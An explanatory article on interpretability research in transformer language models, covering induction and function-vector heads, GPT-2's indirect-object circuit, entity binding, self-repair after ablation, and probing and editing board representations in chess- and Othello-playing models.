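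How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how developers build it. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary 36-layer model, one grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of its own layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot learning depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when the researchers ablated a large share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the ordinary one. Models trained on the same data can therefore differ in how separate the two functions are.

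### Did the later heads need the earlier ones?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

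Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations. Induction might be a stepping stone, an early and simpler mechanism that the model replaces when it finds a better one. Alternatively, function-vector heads might combine induction with something else, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt leaned towards the first explanation, since ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage. They suggested testing it by removing induction heads during training.

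Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. If "urs" had already followed "D" in a text, for example, they ignored the loss on "urs" when it followed "D" again. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

The method suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model with ordinary training. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens did not explain the difference. Only one head reached a matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and there was no sudden transition.

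Yet the model learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. The right answer sometimes appeared among the examples by chance, which favours a model that copies. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, the model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed, and the model relied on them for these tasks.

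Although function-vector heads often develop from strong induction heads, they do not seem to need strong induction heads to form. The experiment is less informative about matching than about copying, because some heads still attended to the right place, though many of them then made the matching token less likely. Part of the matching may come from a network's random starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained early layer into an untrained model, the highest matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Function-vector heads could therefore still have developed from a weak ability to match. The accuracies are also low, and the main results come from a single training run for each method.

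Two mechanisms can share an origin and still be separate in the trained model. Two of the small bones in the human middle ear evolved from jawbones, but a doctor can test a patient's hearing without knowing how the patient chews. Similarly, a researcher who ablates induction heads after training can learn what they do now without knowing what they did earlier in training.

The origin matters more to someone who wants to change how a model trains. In the grown model that Kapl and colleagues studied, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them from just two. Changing one of those two early on could have affected heads throughout the final model, even though the copies later trained independently. An ablation can therefore test whether parts are separable in a finished model, but not whether they could have developed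 separately.

### Copying words or copying meanings

A model can copy a familiar word either token by token or as a unit. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) looks for heads that do each. The word "waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w", the head is probably copying the whole word. The paper calls these heads *concept induction heads*. Ordinary induction heads, which it calls *token induction heads*, raise the probability of the next token only.

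Token heads tend to attend to the next token they will copy, while concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually store the word's meaning. Some heads do both.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind of head in models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and had the models complete a list of words by copying or translating an earlier list. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads destroyed the ability to copy nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact, while removing concept heads harmed those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because the remaining kind of head was enough. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but in Pythia-6.9b the effect of removing token heads was less clear.

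This is some of the best evidence that copying has separable parts, and it also illustrates separation of scales. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. The token heads are essential if the observable is the exact text of the output, but can largely be ignored if it is the meaning. These examples involve only ablation, so they do not show that the meaning would survive every change to those heads.

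Activation patching also separated meaning from language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language but not the meaning. The separation is incomplete, though, because in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

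The two routes can share one residual stream. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of concept heads to pick out part of Llama-2-7b's internal activity. Within that part, subtracting "Greece" from "Athens" and adding "China" gives roughly "Beijing". This kind of arithmetic found the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unfiltered activity. Token heads pick out a different part, which represents spelling and word forms, and where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing".

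Concept heads may also develop from token heads. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had copied tokens earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

### The same algorithm at several levels

Induction can also work on the roles that tokens play. In the sequence "cat pen cat, sun box sun, cup key", the next word should be "cup", because the third word in each group repeats the first. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B problems like this with randomly chosen tokens. After two examples, the model answered correctly 95% of the time.

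They describe three stages. Heads in early layers label each token by its role, so that "cat", "sun" and "cup" all become A. *Symbolic induction heads* in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles and predict that another A comes next. Heads in later layers then look up which token is A in the current group. Ablating the most important heads in any one stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while ablating the least important heads in the same layers did so only after almost all were gone. Induction here depends on the first stage to supply the roles and on the third to turn the predicted role into a token.

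Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are separate sets, because the two scores have a correlation of only 0.13 across the model's heads. This is weaker evidence than it seems because most heads score low on both measures, which is why Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on such correlations. Yang and colleagues also consider symbolic induction heads and function vector heads essentially the same, because those scores have a correlation of 0.82. But they calculated both scores on the same kind of problem, which makes agreement more likely, and function vectors for other tasks might come from other heads. The heads' outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

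A similar circuit can copy an operation. If the examples in a prompt are "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model may infer that it should add one to every sum. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced this to heads arranged much like an induction circuit, except that they carry "+1" to the equals sign. Each head contributes a different part of the operation. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

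These variants share the copying step and differ in what they match, which is clearest in a larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in this model that helps with rhymes. When a line of a poem ends in "gleam", the head attends to the line break after an earlier line that ended in "dream". It matches the "ee" sound, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads in the same model match words across languages, antonyms, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

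If the layers of a network corresponded to levels of abstraction, literal induction would come first and more abstract kinds later. The studies disagree about this:

| | Literal induction heads | More abstract heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | Early to middle layers | Slightly deeper (function vectors) |
| Feucht and colleagues | Scattered, more often in late layers | Early to middle layers (concepts) |
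| Luger and colleagues | Often in early layers | Middle layers (fuzzy matching) |

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt, like Luger and colleagues, identified literal induction heads by where they attend. Feucht and colleagues identified them by their effect on the output, which might favour heads near the end of the network. The models studied also differ. In any case, it isn't safe to assume that copying happens in the early layers and more abstract processing in the later ones.

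Because the same algorithm recurs in this way, a researcher who understands the copying step in a small model can reasonably expect to find it in a larger one. But induction is not a level of its own, because a head's level of abstraction depends on the representations it matches. Studying one head alone can also give too narrow a picture of it. Luger and colleagues found that an early head that other researchers had studied for its role in measuring line length also connects the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Likewise, a test on repeated random tokens can show that a head performs induction, but not that it does nothing else.

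Induction heads depend on the rest of the network mainly through matching. To predict where the head will attend when the model copies "Dursley", a researcher only needs to know that an earlier head recorded the preceding token. Predicting where the rhyming head will attend also requires knowing how earlier layers represent the sound of a word, which the researcher could not learn from the "Dursley" example.

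## Do the circuits that keep track of names stand alone?

An induction head can also be part of a larger circuit, such as the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this circuit, which has since become a standard test case.

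### How GPT-2 small settles on "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a similar sentence about three unrelated people, but let the change travel along only one route, such as straight to the output or into one later head. Working backwards from the output, they found three steps, which the model carries out in this order:

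1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads contribute a similar record by attending to "went", the word after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John", pick up the record and write a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* attend from "to" back to the names. Because of the signal, most of their attention goes to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

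Induction heads would normally raise the probability of "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the place where "John" first appeared. Someone who knew only that induction heads copy would not have predicted this. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer operates.

The first step of the circuit depends very little on the names themselves. Patching in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Altering the information about position instead had at least 88% of that effect.

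### What the circuit needs from the rest of the model

The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads and measured the gap between the model's output scores for "Mary" and "John". The circuit alone produced 87% of the original gap.

This test is lenient. The researchers replaced each ablated output with its average over sentences that had the same grammatical template but other names, which preserved information about the grammar. They also left the MLP blocks in place. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The 87% result therefore shows that the other heads need not supply much information about the names, but the 26 heads may still need the grammatical information in the averages.

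A stricter test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and check whether the two still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or one type of head at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the original gap.

The circuit is also specific to one kind of text. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. Understanding the circuit helped them predict this failure but not fully explain it, because the S-inhibition heads also attended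 to the second "Mary", which is absent from the original sentences.

### Who loves pie?

Keeping track of names often means remembering what goes with each one. To say who loves pie after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model must connect "Ann" with "pie". Researchers call this *binding*. The usual explanation was that models rely on position, first finding that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieving the name from that clause.

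Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this mechanism works poorly in longer lists and that models supplement it with two others. A *lexical* mechanism locates the clause that contains the word in the question. A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer word.

They separated the three by patching between prompts chosen so that each of the three would lead to a different answer. For example, the original prompt might pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the activity at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the first. If the activity encodes a position, the model should now answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it encodes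 the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

With 20 clauses, position was the main mechanism at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms accounted for many of the other answers. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

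The three mechanisms interact. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby clauses, for example, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one weaker. Yet a simple, coarse-grained description captures their combined effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a formula whose only inputs are the three clauses that the mechanisms point to matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every clause as equally likely. However, the three-clause formula predicts probabilities averaged over many prompts, so it could miss rare failures.

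*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace where models store such information. The subspace works like a grid, with one cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. Moving an activation from one cell to another changes which attribute the model predicts.

Bindings can also change partway through a text. A typical prompt in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) puts a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swaps the contents and asks what is in Box R. The models seem to leave their original records of both boxes unchanged when they read about the swap, and to apply it only when they have to answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise concludes that models gather the relevant context when they reach the question,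 rather than tracking the state of the world step by step.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of Oh and Demberg's questions, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. But this circuit contains none of the heads they had expected to supply the original binding. A likely reason is that the test removed only the outputs of heads, so the residual stream still carried that information. As with the indirect-object circuit, a small set of heads can finish the task once other parts of the model have prepared the input.

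### The same heads copy colours

If a circuit for names stood alone, other tasks would not use its heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first confirmed that the indirect-object circuit exists in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. Their second task was to name the colour of an object, such as the pencil on a table that holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

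The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads between them and shared 25, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. Both circuits detect a repeated word, use it to decide what to copy, and do the copying with mostly the same heads. The main difference is that the indirect-object circuit marks the name to avoid, while the colour circuit gathers information about the object in the question to show which colour to choose.

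GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same to a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 93.7%. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the account of the indirect-object circuit predicts.

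The researchers had to tell the heads which colours were wrong, so the result does not mean that the model could have solved the task unaided. Changing the fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, so some of the improvement came from lowering the wrong colours' scores directly. But the experiment does show that the model can suppress some options and copy another with both names and colours.

Merullo and colleagues point out that GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit the model uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The indirect-object circuit's overlap with the colour-task circuit therefore probably reflects a similar operation in the two tasks, although some of it could come from the general-purpose heads that Li and Subramani describe.

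Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found similar reuse in a small transformer that they trained to edit strings of symbols. The circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its first and last symbols could also copy a string unchanged, and merging circuits produced some abilities that the separate circuits lacked. However, the tasks came from an existing benchmark designed so that its operations build on one another, which makes reuse more likely than in ordinary text.

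If there are modules here, they seem to correspond to operations, such as copying, rather than tasks, such as tracking names. Removing the copying heads from GPT-2 medium to stop it from tracking names would also make it worse at naming colours.

### When later heads make up for a loss

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, they were surprised that the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. The drop was small because other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, started copying the name instead. They suspected this resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

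McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred answer.

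Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the score of the correct token. The total effect is how much that score falls when they ablate the head and recompute the rest of the network. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3.

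When Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, they found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head taking over. Before a transformer calculates its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

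Another cause is that later neurons often cancel part of what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Such cancellation may be common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even without ablation. The more the earlier layer adds, the more the next one removes. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove much of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so research on its indirect-object circuit may understate the problem.

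Self-repair supports separation of scales. The model's preference for "Mary" can be treated as the coarse behaviour, and whether the name-mover heads work as the fine detail. Disabling the heads, a drastic change in the detail, moved the preference by only 5%. The variation that Rushing and Nanda observed means this stability holds on average, not in every case.

But the same 5% is a very poor measure of what the name-mover heads do. A small drop after an ablation could mean that a head did nothing, or that it did the whole job and another head replaced it. This also undermines the double dissociation as a test for modules, because the test would miss a part that specialises in copying names if removing that part barely harmed performance on the task.

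Researchers can reduce the problem by also measuring direct effects, or by ablating the backups together with the heads they replace. Rushing and Nanda note that the most important heads are still easy to find when repair is incomplete, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. They also had the impression that induction heads do not undergo self-repair, which would make ablations of those heads easier to interpret.

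### The heads change but the algorithm stays

Heads can also replace one another during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked several circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*). In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, so the model's performance did not collapse.

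To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step relied on the expected type of head. For the name movers, for example, they compared the damage from ablating only the S-inhibition heads' input with the damage from ablating all the heads that feed into them. They did this at many checkpoints of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the last step. These shares stayed fairly stable even when individual heads gained or lost a role.

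This particular head copied names for about 26 billion tokens and then stopped. Throughout, some heads detected the repeated name, others suppressed it and others copied the remaining one, and the same was true in a model about 17 times larger. This favours describing the algorithm separately from the heads that carry it out. Which head does which job is a fine detail that can vary without changing the coarse description, much as different arrangements of atoms can give steel the same stiffness.

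This description is incomplete. A share of just over half leaves room for other processes, and the smallest of these models worked without duplicate-token heads. In the Pythia models, heads that lower the scores of repeated words help with the task, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely. The evidence comes from a simple task and one family of models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Anyone who wants to edit or monitor a particular model still has to find the right heads, and may have to find them again after further training.

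### One head, different roles

A head's role can change even in a finished model. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether a small network of points A, B and C had a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One task was to say whether the first two links were both present, forming a path from A to C. The other was to say whether the direct link from A to C was present. Only the question differed between the two tasks.

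The researchers slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later heads responded. In all five models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the pattern of responses depended on the task. In the smallest model, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third.

They then changed the task without changing the prompt, by adding a vector to the activity in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B. The written question still asked about the first fact, but the models answered as if it had asked about the second. Two heads that they tracked in each model also switched to the second fact. In Gemma, the second fact's share of the total response to the three facts rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other.

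It would therefore be wrong to label either head "the head that reads the first fact". But each could still have a fixed, more abstract function. A head's weights are the same in both tasks, so the same input always produces the same output. A head could follow a rule such as "copy whatever the current signal points to" in both tasks even if what it copies changes, as it does when GPT-2 medium uses the same heads for names and colours.

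Changes in a head's influence are harder to describe by looking at that head alone, because they also depend on the state of the components that receive its output. In versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on similar tasks, the researchers made the same change to one head both when the fact in question could affect the answer and when it could not. The mean squared response in a later head was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the fact could affect the answer.

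These results come from artificial puzzles and a few selected heads. Restoring either tracked head to its original output undid less than 2% of the switch in the answer, so neither was essential on its own. Context also mattered more in Gemma than in Qwen. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response using either the map for the current task or the average of the maps for both tasks. The average map's error was more than twice the matching map's in Gemma, but only about 5% larger in Qwen.

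Simon's table of heat flows has one number for each pair of cubicles. A similar table for the heads in Gemma would need different numbers for different tasks, so two heads that seem nearly separate during one task might be closely connected during another.

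## Can a chess position inside a network be studied without the circuits that compute it?

If the links between a model's heads change with the task, it may be easier to study what the model represents than which heads produce it. Chess suits this approach because the rules determine the position after any list of moves, so researchers can check what they read from a network against the true position. The network's representation of the position would be fully independent of the circuits that compute it if someone who knew nothing about those circuits could read it, change it and predict what the model would do with it. The evidence is strong for reading, fairly good for changing and weak for predicting.

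### How a list of moves teaches a network the board

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. He gave the models each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and trained them only to predict the next character, without giving them the rules of chess.

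Keeping track of the board helps with this task because the text leaves out so much. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3, without specifying where it came from. To continue correctly after "N", a model must work out where that player's knights are and which squares they can reach. Memorised games would not help much, because every game in a random sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. Even so, 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. It also scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength.

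*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed this use of chess. If the notation gives each move's starting square, a researcher can prompt a model with a starting square and check whether it continues with a square that the piece there could move to. Access to the true board during training improved models trained on only a small set of games, which suggests that a model needs many games to learn the board from moves alone.

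Karvonen followed up research on the board game Othello. As he recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on random legal games in 2022, and could read the board from its activity only with a nonlinear probe. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Both groups also edited the board inside the model, which then made moves that were legal on the edited board. But the linear methods worked poorly on a model trained on about 130,000 games between people, so it was unclear whether networks form such boards only from huge sets of artificial games. Karvonen trained his chess model on 120 times as many human games.

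### Reading the position and changing it

Karvonen's probes multiply the 512 numbers in the residual stream by a table of learned weights to score each of the 13 things a square can hold: nothing, or one of six kinds of piece on either side. He trained a separate probe for every square and layer on 10,000 games and tested it on another 10,000. The best probes for the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one error in every four positions. Accuracy was only 74.7% on a network with random weights, and presumably even that high because so many squares are empty that guessing works fairly well.

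To find out whether the model uses this information, Karvonen took 5,000 positions, found a piece the model was about to move, and removed that piece from the internal board without changing the text. For a pawn on c2, he subtracted the c2 probe's direction for "my pawn":

x′ = x − αp.

Here x is the activity in the residual stream, p is the direction and α is the strength of the edit. The edited model should choose moves that are legal on a board without the pawn, and it did so 92% of the time. The unedited model did so 40.5% of the time, and when it failed, it had typically moved the missing piece.

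The edit was imperfect. Afterwards, 8% of the model's moves were illegal, whereas on a real board almost none are, and the probes showed the other pawns less distinctly. Some of this came from using the same edit strength for every position. When Karvonen searched for the best strength in each case, the share of legal moves rose to about 98%, which is an upper bound for the method. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) reports near-perfect edits of the Othello board with similar linear directions.

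The chess models also estimated how good the players were, which helps predict their moves. A probe told apart players rated below 1550 and players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Karvonen then averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the model as a "skill vector". In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, so the model was probably imitating weak players, and the vector restored some of the ability it already had. From the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only slightly, but subtracting a similar one cut the score from 69.6% to 11.9%.

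The model still played legal moves more than 98% of the time after these skill edits, so skill can vary widely while the board representation stays usable. This is only half of a double dissociation, though, and Karvonen chose the strength of the edits to keep the moves legal.

These experiments are the best evidence that the position can be studied without its circuits, because Karvonen read and edited it without identifying any head or neuron that computes it. He did have to know which layer to edit. In the 8-layer model, an edit to the fifth layer alone made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. The same kind of edit gave 7.7% at the first layer and 42.5% at the last, compared with 41% for no edit. So editing the position works only in the middle of the network, after the model has computed the position and before it has selected a move.

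### A board assembled from local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report that Karvonen also co-authored, found evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. A programmer would probably instead write one routine that goes through the game and flips the right discs after each move.

One of these rules operates in the first two layers. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but when B4 or C4 is "mine", the rule is wrong and the model reaches the correct answer only in later layers. Across many games, the probability that the model assigned to a square went up and down from layer to layer, as one would expect if the model were adding up many unreliable hints.

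The step from board to move looks similar. Othello has 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal. For about 75% of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that signalled the pattern, or a group of patterns permitting the same move, almost without error. Other neurons seemed to respond mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps because corner squares are rarely available early in the game. The researchers could not rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the local rules.

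A transformer may be unable to track an Othello board with a self-contained circuit for flipping discs. One reader pointed out that the discs a move flips depend on which discs earlier moves flipped, so such a circuit would need its own past outputs as inputs. A transformer processes all positions in the text in parallel, layer by layer, and by the time a layer could read a finished earlier board, the current board is finished too. Another reader noted that the obvious method takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has eight layers. Network designs that carry a state forward from one move to the next would not face this limit. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million games for comparing how well different designs track the exact position.

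Even if a network computes the board with a messy set of rules, it might still be possible to study the board without them. An ordinary program that checks legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and nobody needs to follow those checks to use the answer. But if each of the network's rules is only usually right, the board is reliable only where their mistakes cancel, and a researcher who studies only the board cannot tell where that is.

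### What ordinary games conceal

High average accuracy is weak evidence against such failures. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It scores almost perfectly on the usual test, the share of moves that are legal, without any information about the board.

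Two different positions can permit exactly the same next moves and differ only in the moves they permit much later, so checking next moves alone can fail to distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuations will be legal after only one of the sequences, and the model should accept them after that sequence and reject them after the other.

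They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The models chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the street map implied by their choices contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. When the researchers introduced detours, the models' route planning broke down.

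Chess networks fail in much the same way when an opponent tries to make them play illegal moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, and had an adversary play White against them. The adversary always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. One of the models had learned from the same 16 million human games that Karvonen used. Models trained on that much data play legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games, but the adversary still drew an illegal move from this one in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings. When each side first made 30 random moves, the figure rose to 86%. An opponent that moved at random drew an illegal move in 11% of games with familiar openings and in half of those with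 random ones.

A model's internal board can be accurate in ordinary games and unreliable in strange ones because training reinforces a distinction only if it affects the next move in games that occur often enough. Suppose a model assumed that any white knight on f3 had come from g1, and therefore that g1 was empty. This would nearly always be right in games between people, so training would do little to correct it. An adversary could expose the mistake by bringing the other knight to f3 while the first was still on g1. The board would therefore meet the ε criterion on average but not in the worst case.

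A chess position is also not quite a closed level, because where the pieces stand does not determine every legal move. For example, White may castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved, and Karvonen's probes do not record this.

### Does the model act on the board that researchers read?

An illegal move could mean that the model represents the board incorrectly, or that it represents the board correctly but chooses a bad move. Balogh and Jelasity tried to distinguish these cases with a second adversary, which picked the moves that most increased the error of a linear board probe. If the model relied on the board that the probe read, this attack should have been powerful. Against the model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in only about 6% of games. Letting the model choose the moves for both sides, with White's illegal moves corrected, led to an illegal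 move in 29% of games.

In about four fifths of the cases where the attack on the probe did work against that model, the model played a move that was illegal even on the board the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes to the final layer that would most improve the probe were nearly perpendicular to those that would most improve the choice of move. They conclude that the board plays no causal role in most of their models.

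That conclusion is probably too strong, because they placed their probes at the last layer. Karvonen's edits at the last layer of his 8-layer model had almost no effect either, although his edits in the middle layers worked well. The board representation at the last layer may be left over from a finished calculation. The two sets of models also differ in size and notation, so a fair test would repeat the attack with probes in the middle layers.

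Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt about Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. A model that organises games by their position should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. The Othello models tended to group games by which moves were legal next. They may therefore rely more on the set of legal moves, which is coarser than the board, than on the board itself, even though a probe can read the whole board from them.

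The model may also depend on information that nobody has thought to look for. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero receives the board as input, so it does not need to reconstruct it. But in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela also represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on them. In those positions, a researcher who read only the current board from the network would miss part of the reason for the move.

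### Starting from concepts or from components

Karvonen works *top-down*, choosing a concept, finding a direction that represents it, and leaving the mechanism for later. The best-known statement of this approach is *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, which treats representations, rather than neurons or circuits, as the main unit of study. Karvonen's skill vector uses one of the techniques it describes. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that researchers should describe such systems at a high level instead of trying to reduce them to small mechanisms, an approach that assumes separation of scales.

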